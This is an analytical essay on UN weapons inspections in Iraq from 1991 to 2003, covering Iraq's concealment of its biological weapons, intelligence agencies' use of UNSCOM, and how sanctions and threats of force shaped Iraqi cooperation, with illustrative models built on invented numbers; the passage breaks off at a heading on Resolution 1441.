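The inspectors' worst miss was Iraq's biological weapons program. Iraq built its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad between March and December 1988, without foreign contractors. Western intelligence did not know about it, and nobody bombed it in 1991. That April, Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons program. It then presented Al Hakam as a plant for products such as vaccines and animal-feed protein.

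Inspectors first visited the site in September 1991 and noticed many oddities, including air defences, bunker-like buildings, long distances between parts of the site and a weak commercial case for the product. They took samples, which one laboratory reported as clean. They also assumed that nobody would grow dangerous germs in a plant with so little protection for its workers, but Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk. Foreign governments sent UNSCOM to many suspected biological sites, but none of these was part of the program, and three of the real sites were never on the lists.

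The inspectors made their breakthrough by accounting for materials. Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than it could explain. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used the medium to make biological weapons agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive program and to producing agents in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons.

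The following month Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and led UNSCOM to a chicken farm that held boxes of documents. Iraq then admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs with biological agents, and had also made agents at a vaccine plant and an agricultural research centre. Most of these disclosures came from Iraq's reaction to the defection, not from Kamel's own testimony. When the IAEA questioned him about a nuclear bomb, he said that the prewar work had consisted only of studies and had never come close to a test.

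The inspectors had therefore uncovered the program but not the weapons before Kamel left. In October 1991, chemical inspectors had even supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs of the type Iraq used for biological agents, without understanding what the bombs' black stripes and unusual inner coating meant.

The defection also discredited much of UNSCOM's earlier work. *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, a declassified Department of Defense note, states that before August 1995 UNSCOM had essentially judged Iraq compliant on everything except biological weapons. UNSCOM itself conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, partly because it had taken Iraq's declarations at face value. Afterwards it reasonably insisted on physical or documentary proof, but Iraq had by then destroyed much of it.

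### The weapons Iraq destroyed alone

Resolution 687 required international supervision of the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, but in the summer and autumn of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, including two-thirds of its remaining Scud-type missiles and, by its own account, all its biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted destroying the missiles and chemical weapons but claimed to have no records of doing so.

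Because of the secrecy, inspectors could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed all its weapons or kept some. Suppose a government blows up 100 bombs in the desert without witnesses, and inspectors later find fragments of 70. The other 30 may have been destroyed or hidden, and the government can offer only its word. Iraq's accounts had many such gaps. It said it had destroyed 29,662 chemical munitions on its own, nearly all of them empty. According to figures reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, UNSCOM could accept the destruction of about 13,660. It could not verify the destruction of some 15,900 that Iraq said it had melted.

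By then, Iraq's statements had little credibility. It first claimed that it had lost several missile launchers in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. When confronted with evidence in 1997, it said it had destroyed them in October 1991. It often said that documents did not exist and later produced them. UNMOVIC lists several possible motives for the concealment, including saving valuable equipment, keeping the option to rearm, protecting suppliers and guarding against foreign spies, but could not tell which was the main one.

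In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document back. If it was right, even the starting figure for working out what remained in 1991 was wrong. The next month Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had to disclose and the inspectors had to verify, because Iraq controlled the most basic information. That was a sound rule about who should supply evidence, but it didn't settle what the Council should conclude if the evidence no longer existed.

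### "Qualitative disarmament"

Ritter ran UNSCOM's investigations of Iraqi concealment and later criticized its standard of proof. In June 2000, when no inspectors were in Iraq, he argued that the Council had confused quantitative with qualitative disarmament. The first means accounting for every weapon, component and document, while the second means removing any meaningful ability to make or use the weapons. He thought Iraq had been qualitatively disarmed by 1997.

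He argued that producing chemical weapons takes several hundred tons of precursors and a distinctive arrangement of equipment, and that regular monitoring would detect both. He also gave little weight to the missing mustard shells, because UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 12,747 out of about 13,500 and a serious chemical attack by artillery takes thousands. He conceded that the records on biological weapons were poor, but noted that monitors had repeatedly searched laboratories, breweries and feed plants without finding any meaningful violation. He proposed that the Council adopt the qualitative standard, restore monitoring and lift sanctions once inspectors had verified the result.

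UNSCOM had already set out most of the case against tolerating small remnants and relying on monitoring. About 550 mustard shells were missing, and a dozen recovered in 1997 and 1998 still held agent 94 to 97 per cent pure. Iraq also had the industry and knowledge to make biological agents quickly. A few missiles with anthrax warheads could threaten a neighbouring city, so tolerating small remnants is much riskier for biological weapons than for artillery shells. Monitoring had also failed at times. Iraq hid two missile projects from the inspectors in 1992 and 1993, and was still secretly importing missile gyroscopes in 1995. Monitoring can also detect rearmament only while the monitors are in the country, and in 2000 they were not.

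### UNMOVIC's inspections, 2002 to 2003

UNMOVIC resumed inspections on 27 November 2002. By the end of February it had carried out more than 550 inspections, all without notice, at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to a summary of its quarterly report by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Access was much better than in the 1990s. Blix told the Council on 7 March that inspectors had met relatively few difficulties and could make visits all over the country without notice, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

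The inspectors' main discovery was the Al Samoud-2 missile, which Iraq had developed from 2001, while no inspectors were in the country. Several test flights had exceeded the permitted 150 kilometres. In February 2003 UNMOVIC ruled that the missile was forbidden, after a panel of international experts had assessed its range. Iraq had declared 97 of them, and inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 before they left. They also found some empty chemical munitions and recovered computer files on a network of foreign missile-part suppliers. Iraq dug up more remains of the biological bombs it had destroyed in 1991, which brought the number verified to 128 of 157.

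Blix reported on 14 February that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he added that the unaccounted-for items might not exist, but that it was up to Iraq to provide the evidence. UNMOVIC's working papers listed about 100 unresolved issues, grouped into 29 clusters. Blix estimated in March that the key remaining tasks would take months. Inspections stopped on 17 March, and the invasion began two days later.

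### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. Charles Duelfer, who had taken the inspectors through the presidential sites in 1998, was leading it by the time of its main report in September 2004. It concluded that the stockpiles were gone. Like UNSCOM seven years earlier, it could not account for two imported Scuds. Its findings on biological weapons were similar to UNMOVIC's, except that Iraqi scientists told it they had destroyed anthrax near a presidential palace in Baghdad in 1991.

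On this evidence the inspectors had done better than most people thought in 2003. UNMOVIC concluded that the UN's missile assessments had been more accurate than other estimates. It was judging the UN's own work, but the Scud count supports its conclusion. After 1995 the inspectors' errors were mostly to suspect Iraq of keeping more than it had. For example, UNSCOM inferred from warhead remains that Iraq had kept some biological warheads after July 1991, and it thought a revealing archive still existed.

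Even the Survey Group could not account for all of Iraq's weapons. One former Iraqi official told it that Iraq had kept about 500 mustard shells, while others insisted that Iraq had destroyed them. If an occupying army could not settle this, the Council's demand for a full accounting was probably impossible to meet. That favours Ritter's standard, and he was right about the chemical, biological and nuclear programs, but he was too confident about missiles. He saw no reason to think that Iraq could have meaningfully rebuilt any of its capabilities since the inspectors left. Iraq had in fact begun developing another missile, the Al Fatah, in 1999, and the Survey Group later judged that it was forbidden too.

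### How much a clean inspection proves

A simple calculation shows how far failed searches should change someone's mind. The numbers are invented. Suppose an official is 80 per cent sure that a country has hidden weapons, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each inspection would find existing weapons 10 per cent of the time, so it would miss them 90 per cent of the time. If there are no weapons, every inspection comes up clean. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, says to multiply the odds by 0.9 for each clean inspection:

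odds after 20 clean inspections = 4 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.49

Odds of 0.49 to 1 are a probability of about 33 per cent. The official should now think the weapons probably do not exist, but a one-in-three chance is still worrying.

Now suppose that the host can move the weapons when it sees inspectors coming, which cuts the chance of finding them to 2 per cent per visit. The odds after 20 clean inspections are 4 × 0.98²⁰, or about 2.7, so the official should still be about 73 per cent sure that the host has weapons. Bringing that belief down to 33 per cent would take a little over 100 clean visits. Two people who start from the same belief and see the same results can therefore reasonably disagree if they have different views of how well the host can hide weapons.

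The example assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the chance of discovery stays constant and, most importantly, that each visit is an independent test. Under those assumptions, UNMOVIC's 550 inspections would push the belief below one in ten thousand, even with a 2 per cent chance of discovery per visit. Nobody should have been that sure in March 2003, because inspections can share a blind spot. Al Hakam passed several visits for the same reason each time. If there is an even chance that any weapons are somewhere the inspectors will never look, no number of clean visits can bring the official's belief below about 67 per cent. Lowering it further requires a different kind of evidence, such as supplier records, interviews or the destruction logs that Iraq said it did not have.

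## How intelligence agencies used the inspections

UNSCOM got much of its outside evidence about Iraq from national intelligence services. The Security Council designed it in April 1991 to check an Iraqi declaration. When that declaration proved incomplete, UNSCOM had to look for things Iraq was hiding, but it had no satellites, spy planes or agents. It also had no one who could read aerial photographs, because the UN employed no professional photo interpreters, as Scott Ritter explained in FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam*.

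Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined in September 1991 to set up an Information Assessment Unit in New York, which collected photographs and reports from governments and used them to choose sites to inspect. His interview for Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) is an unusually detailed inside account, but he gave it two months after resigning in protest at American policy.

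Governments supplied most of the inspectors and often went on paying them. The UN paid Ritter until early 1994, but when he returned permanently in 1995, new hiring rules prevented the UN from employing him. The US Department of Defense paid him instead, and UNSCOM had to ask Washington to extend his contract every six months. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head from 1993, was on loan from the US State Department. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), he described himself as a link to the American government and said the deputy's post had been an American one from the start. During the crisis of autumn 1997, Russia proposed five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, but UNSCOM's commissioners did not agree.

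UNSCOM also needed intelligence because of who was hiding the weapons. It concluded that the Iraqi security services responsible for concealment also guarded Saddam Hussein, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened to learn where Iraq was moving documents would also learn about Saddam's protection.

### What went in and what came out

In April 1991 Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, wrote to about 185 governments asking for information on Iraq's weapons. Ritter thought that about 35 replied. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia set up a centre in Bahrain called Gateway, where they briefed inspectors on their way to Baghdad. American officials there could show a team a satellite picture only hours old, then take it back. They showed such pictures only to Americans until UNSCOM's staff threatened to stop using the centre.

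Israel had been passing reports to the United States in the hope that UNSCOM would get them. American rules barred the government from releasing another country's intelligence unless American sources confirmed it, so the reports piled up in Washington. In October 1994 Ekeus sent Ritter and two colleagues, a Russian and a German, to Israel to ask for direct help. Ritter recalled Ekeus warning him that "if this gets out, we're dead". Ritter later said that without Israel's help the inspections would have run out of useful information by the end of 1995.

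Information also flowed back to governments. Inspectors on loan signed an agreement not to report to their governments without the chairman's permission. Ekeus said that in 1991 he stopped American team leaders from reporting directly to Washington. Later he allowed some reporting if governments were open with him about it. Ritter called this naive, saying that all inspectors supplied by governments briefed them privately anyway. He accused Russia of sending some inspectors purely to collect information, which its embassy in Baghdad then passed to Tariq Aziz. He acknowledged that "you didn't mind it when the government's on your side."

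### Four operations

Press reports often ran together four operations that differed in who controlled them and how much UNSCOM knew.

| Operation | What it collected | Who at UNSCOM knew | Who got the raw material | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 flights, from August 1991 | Aerial photographs | All staff | The United States first, then UNSCOM | Undisputed |
| Scanner missions, 1996 to 1997 | Radio traffic of Iraq's security services | Ekeus and the inspectors involved | Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States | US and UN officials confirmed it |
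| American-run listening system, from March 1998 | The same kind of traffic | Some staff knew of it, but only Butler and Duelfer could see its results | The United States | US officials confirmed it, but its purpose is in dispute |
| Antennas in the camera network, from 1996 | Ordinary military communications | Reportedly only Duelfer | The United States | Anonymous officials and classified documents |

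The American U-2 flew from Taif in Saudi Arabia. UNSCOM sent lists of targets through the State Department, and it could ask for a picture every hour while a team was at a site. American analysts in Washington processed the film and sent back prints and written reports. UNSCOM later obtained the film as well, and from 1995 it took rolls to Israel with written American permission. American analysts tended to study fixed facilities, while the Israelis had experience finding mobile weapons. The flights were public, and UNSCOM chose the targets, but Iraq still had to accept regular photography by a hostile government that saw all the film.

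The scanner missions went further, because inspectors collected the intelligence themselves. The Washington Post described the missions in an article on 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. In 1995 Ritter suggested that Israel lend inspectors commercial radio scanners and recorders, and Ekeus approved the missions the next year. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq, mapped the frequencies the security services used, and sent the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some recordings caught warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide things. Decoding took too long to help the team on the spot, but it showed UNSCOM how the concealment worked.

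The operation is well documented, though accounts differ on the details. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that the United States supplied the scanners and that inspectors could listen from their Baghdad headquarters. In a September 1996 memo to the CIA's director, quoted in the Washington Post (Gellman, 1999), Ekeus complained that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and could not get the data, so UNSCOM did not control what its own missions produced.

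These missions were part of a plan called Shake the Tree, in which UNSCOM timed inspections so that it could watch and listen to Iraq's response. Ritter said that teams sometimes went to sites where they knew there was nothing, just to see how Iraq reacted. The tactic served disarmament, but it gave some support to Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM was staging provocations.

In March 1998 the United States took over the listening. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that picked out the frequencies its National Security Agency (NSA) wanted and relayed the signals through a neighbouring country to the agency's headquarters. American officials said Ekeus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq found the scanners on them. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to drop out so that it could control the results.

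UNSCOM could no longer check what it was missing, because the NSA returned only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. Some UNSCOM officials suspected the NSA of delaying transcripts to hide how good the system was. The Americans eventually let UNSCOM officials visit the agency to look at raw material. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen 1999) includes Ritter's inside account of the system. An Australian specialist, requested by UNSCOM to operate the equipment, arrived in July 1998. Within weeks he told Ritter that he was handling a very high volume of data, was getting no feedback, and doubted that the work matched UNSCOM's purpose. His account is second-hand, but it fits American officials' statement that they kept material they judged irrelevant to UNSCOM.

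The fourth operation is the most damaging, if the reports are right. UNSCOM began monitoring Iraqi plants by video camera in 1993, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in a second article on 2 March, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them that intercepted microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Satellites and aircraft struggle to pick up such links because the signal travels in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop.

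According to Gellman's sources, the United States did not tell Ekeus or Butler because it did not want its access to depend on an international body that might stop operating. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer, who did not return the newspaper's calls. Even close allies were not told. An Iranian agent noticed encrypted transmissions from the UN's Baghdad headquarters and reported them to Tehran. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but got none.

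Ekeus doubted the story. He said the relay stations stood in the open, and Iraqi technicians took them apart so often that they would have noticed anything odd. His objection carries some weight, and the US government never confirmed the report. But US officials had denied in January that they put agents on UN teams, and in March government spokesmen would not repeat the denial. UNSCOM's own technical staff also noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission while U-2s were overhead. The story is probably true in outline, but the account of what the antennas picked up rests on anonymous sources.

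### The American defence, Butler's denial and Ritter's charges

According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration argued that UN resolutions asked governments to help UNSCOM, and that Iraq was to blame if the people hiding weapons also protected its president. This defence is fairly convincing for the scanner missions, which Ekeus had approved. It doesn't justify the hidden antennas, because UNSCOM had not asked for them and had no use for reports on troop movements.

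The administration was less consistent about how it used the material. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM went into efforts to change Iraq's government. Two months earlier, other officials had told the Washington Post that what the United States kept had been of little value in its campaign against that government, so someone had evidently considered it for that use.

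Butler said that he had never approved help that served one government's own purposes, and called it "completely false" that he had handed an intelligence function to the Americans. His denial is hard to reconcile with the American account of the 1998 takeover, unless he meant that the United States had installed its own system and UNSCOM had given nothing away. He seems to have been sincere about the antennas, since he reportedly told associates when he heard of them that if it was all true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

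Ritter accused the United States of cutting UNSCOM off from the intercepts after the takeover. He told Lynch that the United States had not briefed UNSCOM once by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. The Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. He denied it and said the US government had approved his work there. Since only Butler and Duelfer had access, Ritter was in a poor position to know what they received.

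In a book due out that spring, Ritter went further and wrote that nine CIA officers were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organized it. The New York Times noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims. He also insisted to Vest and Madsen that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover in Baghdad without his knowledge, but Gellman's sources said some had. Ritter is a good witness to the operations he ran, but less reliable on those he was kept out of. His complaint was mostly about who controlled UNSCOM's spying, which he thought was lawful as long as UNSCOM was in charge of it.

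### The trade-off between transparency and security

UNSCOM's troubles illustrate a wider problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections which show that a state is keeping an agreement can also show an enemy how to attack that state. A workable deal therefore needs monitoring that makes secret arming too risky but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

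They express this in a model where one state may arm and another monitors it. If we leave out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from being armed rather than caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

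With invented values of 20 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitoring has to catch about 17 per cent of attempts in progress if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the state can arm faster and the chance is 20 per cent, the figure rises to about 44 per cent. Suppose that inspections able to catch more than 30 per cent would expose so much that the monitor would prefer to attack. The slower state can then accept a deal with monitoring between 17 and 30 per cent, but the faster state cannot accept any deal, even though both sides would be better off with one than with an arms race or a war.

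The second requirement is harder to meet when the banned activity sits next to other secrets, as it did in Iraq. In September 1997, by Ritter's account, an American inspector named Diane Seaman surprised two men carrying briefcases at a building she was inspecting. The papers inside came from the Special Security Organization, one of the services that protected Saddam Hussein, and referred to a germ that Iraq had once put in weapons. That night a convoy of inspectors drove towards the organization's offices, in the middle of Baghdad's presidential district. Guards aimed guns at them and turned them back. Even though the inspectors had good reason to go there, the guards could reasonably fear a night visit by a convoy that included American and British military men.

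Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections to protect its regime, not to hide weapons, and that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between inspections and the regime's security. Their account is less persuasive about the years before 1995, when Iraq was hiding an entire biological weapons program. They also write that nearly all the blocked visits involved palaces or the security services, but in 1993 Iraq refused cameras at missile test stands, which posed little risk to the president's safety. They are more persuasive on why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had little left to hide, and on why American officials misread this as proof of weapons.

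In the model, the inspector and the potential attacker are the same party. In practice they can be separate, and Coe and Vaynman mention using a third party as one way to ease the problem. UNSCOM was supposed to be that third party, but its reliance on American staff and equipment made it a poor one.

Technical limits on what inspectors see can also help. In talks on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. The final treaty had narrower rules. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

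### Damage to UNSCOM and the rules for UNMOVIC

Iraq had stopped cooperating months before newspapers reported the eavesdropping, and the inspectors had already left the country, but the affair made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. One adviser to Annan told Gellman that the UN "cannot be party to an operation to overthrow one of its member states". Reports that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its bombing in December 1998 made UNSCOM's return even harder. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would leave when his term ended in June, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition.

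In March 1999, a UN panel on Iraqi disarmament, most of whose members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, called for monitoring that was "if anything, more intrusive". Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the panel also wanted UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments.

UNMOVIC adopted that approach. The Security Council made its staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government, and the UN paid them. Blix recruited about 270 people from 44 countries, roughly three times the number of countries UNSCOM had drawn on, according to the Mail & Guardian. Only a quarter had worked for UNSCOM. There were 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. Blix said he would immediately dismiss anyone he caught spying.

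His other rule was that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would not get inspection results in exchange. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought refusing all exchange would be a mistake. When inspectors found equipment with both civilian and military uses, they had routinely asked the country that made it for more information, and governments could use inspectors' findings to prosecute illegal exporters. The institute considered such exchanges quite different from using inspections for intelligence missions outside their mandate. The rule also gave agencies less reason to share their best material, although they had their own reasons to help UNMOVIC find weapons.

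UNMOVIC still depended on intelligence agencies. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that inspectors in a closed society needed information from defectors and intelligence agencies, but had to judge it critically. One tip led to a stash of documents. Blix explained in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that UNMOVIC never found another, so it could not tell whether Iraq was hiding papers in private homes or one scientist had taken his work home.

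The new rules dealt best with the arrangements that UNSCOM's chairmen had approved. An inspector on a UN salary did not need a government to renew his contract, and a chairman who refused to trade information would not send recordings to three countries for decoding. The rules could do much less about spying that a chairman knew nothing about, because an inspector with a UN contract could still talk to his government when he got home. The United States could also still see whatever its U-2s photographed for UNMOVIC in early 2003.

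In a Reuters report cited by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Blix admitted that he could not rule out spies on his team. Before the war, John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix believed the photographs could only have come from inside his office, but Wolf would not say how he got them. Blix told Macaskill, in *blix i was a target too*, that a staff member might have leaked them, though he thought this unlikely, or that someone might have broken into the office's secure fax.

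Staffing rules would not have exposed the hidden antennas either. Finding them would have required someone outside the American government with the skill and authority to examine the equipment before it was installed. Iraqi technicians had the chance to take the relays apart afterwards and, if Gellman's sources are right, missed the antennas.

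## Sanctions, threats of force and the attacks of 1998 and 2003

Iraq had strong reasons to keep inspectors out, including the spies among them, but it repeatedly let them in because it wanted the Security Council to end the trade sanctions and feared American bombing. Both pressures depended on Iraq believing that cooperation would be rewarded, and during the 1990s the United States gave it less and less reason to believe that.

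### The promise of relief

The Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 687 kept most of the ban after the war but set separate tests for lifting it on exports and imports. The ban on exports, mainly oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Lifting the ban on most imports depended more vaguely on the "policies and practices" of Iraq's government. On paper, then, Iraq could sell oil again if it gave up its weapons, whatever the Council thought of its other behaviour.

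But in May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1994 Warren Christopher, President Clinton's secretary of state, wrote that meeting the disarmament conditions would not be enough to end the oil embargo, and his successor, Madeleine Albright, took the same position in March 1997. When Iraq expelled the American inspectors that November, Clinton said the sanctions would stay "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Because the United States could veto any decision that Iraq had disarmed, Iraq had reason to believe from these statements that it could comply fully and get nothing in return.

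Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act on 31 October 1998, after both houses of Congress had passed it easily. It made removing Saddam Hussein's government a stated aim of American policy and authorised up to $97 million in military aid for Iraqi opposition groups, but it did not authorise an American attack. Iraq ended all cooperation with the inspectors the same day. The immediate cause was probably the Security Council's decision the day before, rather than the Act. The Council had agreed terms for a full review of Iraq's compliance, but the United States had kept out a guarantee Iraq had hoped for, that the oil embargo would end once it had disarmed.

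Sanctions relief was also becoming less valuable. From December 1996 Iraq could sell limited amounts of oil to buy food and medicine under the UN's oil-for-food program. On 20 February 1998 the Council raised the limit to $5.256 billion every 180 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2002 it lifted the UN's controls on exports of purely civilian goods to Iraq. In *Iraq and UNSCOM*, a Washington Institute analysis, Eisenstadt (1997) warned that the program would free about $1 billion a year that the government had been spending on food subsidies. A UN inquiry later found that Iraq had also taken about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and illegal surcharges from the companies it traded with.

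The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that ending sanctions had been Saddam Hussein's main aim for years. But he could pursue that aim by wearing down the Security Council's support for sanctions, without opening his palaces to inspectors.

### The human cost

Sanctions made life much worse for ordinary Iraqis. Wages lost most of their value, and millions of people came to depend on government rations. Iraq's government shared the blame, since it turned down an oil-for-food offer in 1991 and did not accept one until 1996. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, resigned in 1998 in protest at the sanctions, and his successor did the same in 2000.

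The most influential evidence was a survey that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published in August 1999. It found that deaths of children under five in government-controlled parts of Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer young children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Campaigners often shortened this to the claim that sanctions had killed half a million children.

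The rise almost certainly did not happen. Several large surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall asked Iraqi mothers about the same years and found no comparable jump. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed them in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 survey, for which UNICEF had relied on government staff to do the fieldwork. Surveys that ask about deaths years earlier can miss some, but it is unlikely that several of them all missed a doubling.

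This shows that a government under sanctions can control much of the evidence about their effects. Many governments accepted the false figures, which helped turn opinion against the sanctions even though Iraq had not disarmed any further. It does not show that the sanctions were harmless, because hunger, poverty and ruined public services cause suffering that death rates do not measure.

### When admitting inspectors pays

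A host gains by admitting inspectors when:

p × R + d × A > S

Here p is the chance that admitting inspectors brings relief from sanctions, and R is what that relief is worth to the host. A is the harm an attack would do to the host, and d is how much admitting inspectors lowers the chance of attack. S is the value of the secrets the host would lose.

The important term is d, because it measures how much compliance reduces the host's expected chance of being attacked. A host that expects a 70 per cent chance of attack if it refuses and 10 per cent if it complies has a d of 0.6. If its enemy will attack anyway, d is zero, however large the enemy's force. Similarly, p is zero if a permanent member has promised to veto sanctions relief.

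The table applies the formula to Iraq with invented numbers, on a scale where a complete end to sanctions is worth 100.

| Date | p × R | d × A | Gain | S | What Iraq did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 13 | 30 | Kept the presidential sites shut |
| Late February 1998 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 53 | 15 | Agreed to escorted visits |
| October 1998 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 9 | 30 | Ended all cooperation |
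| Late 2002 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 301 | 30 | Admitted inspectors almost everywhere |

A better test is whether the terms moved in these directions before Iraq changed course, since numbers picked after the event can always be made to fit. The evidence that they did is fairly good for the winter of 1997–98. By mid-February 1998 the United States and its allies had sent over 30,000 personnel, 20 warships and 400 combat aircraft to the Gulf, according to Diamond and Leklem. France had said it would not oppose military action, and Bahrain and Kuwait had offered bases for strike aircraft. Iraq signed the memorandum on the presidential sites on 23 February. The memorandum also lowered S, because diplomats would accompany the inspectors and Iraq had weeks to empty the buildings.

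The crisis of November 1997 fits this pattern less well. Iraq let the American inspectors return after Russia promised to press for an early end to sanctions. This promise from a friendly power seems to have influenced Iraq's decision, even though the United States could veto any lifting of sanctions.

The formula also treats each crisis as a single choice, which understates how clever Iraq's tactics were. A host that refuses first can wait until the threat becomes serious and then admit inspectors on easier terms. The day after the February deal, Eisenstadt (1998) argued in *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord* that Iraq had learned it had nothing to lose by blocking inspectors, and that the United States had used up much of its allies' goodwill on a threat it did not carry out. He predicted another crisis soon, and Iraq suspended cooperation in August.

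The formula also omits Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections can help an attacker and so reduce d. Iraq had reason to worry about this in late 1998.

### Butler's report and Operation Desert Fox

In mid-November 1998, American bombers were already on their way when Iraq promised to cooperate again, and Clinton called them back. UNSCOM's inspectors returned, and its chairman, Richard Butler, reported on the month that followed in a letter to Kofi Annan dated 15 December.

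Butler wrote that Iraq had handed over very few of the documents UNSCOM had requested, had refused some inspections on Fridays and had blocked a team at an office of the ruling Baath Party in Baghdad. He concluded that UNSCOM could not do the disarmament work the Council had assigned it, but acknowledged that most inspections of sites under regular monitoring had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation. The IAEA, reporting at the same time, said that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed. The two assessments are compatible because the IAEA had few questions left, while UNSCOM was still looking for papers that Iraq might be hiding. Whether Iraq had broken its promise still depended largely on how much weight one gave to a small number of refusals.

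By Butler's later account, the American ambassador advised him that evening to think about his staff's safety. Butler ordered them out without consulting the Council, and they flew out on 16 December. The bombing began that night, while the Council was still discussing his report. Many newspapers later wrote, wrongly, that Iraq had thrown the inspectors out.

In the attack, called Operation Desert Fox, the United States and Britain fired more than 400 cruise missiles and dropped about 600 bombs over four nights. Clinton said the purpose was to weaken Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction and threaten its neighbours. The list of targets suggests a wider purpose. William Arkin, a military analyst, reviewed 100 of them in the Washington Post in January 1999 and counted only 13 connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Another 35 were air defences, which attackers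 usually hit first to protect their own aircraft, and 49 belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police buildings and the special guard units. Planners had avoided some suspected chemical sites for fear of releasing poison. That explains part of the imbalance, but hardly explains why so many of the targets belonged to the regime.

The raids damaged Iraq's missile plants, and American commanders estimated that they had set the missile program back by a year or two. They also ended inspections for almost four years. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return and had little reason to reconsider, since it had been bombed after admitting inspectors, most of whose visits had gone smoothly. American officials could fairly reply that Iraq had promised full cooperation a month before the raids, while bombers were in the air, and had not kept that promise.

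In December 1999 the Council tried to restore the incentive. In the resolution that created UNMOVIC, it offered to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with inspectors for long enough. This was an easier test than complete disarmament, but sanctions would return if the Council didn't renew the suspension. Iraq rejected the offer.

### Resolution 1441

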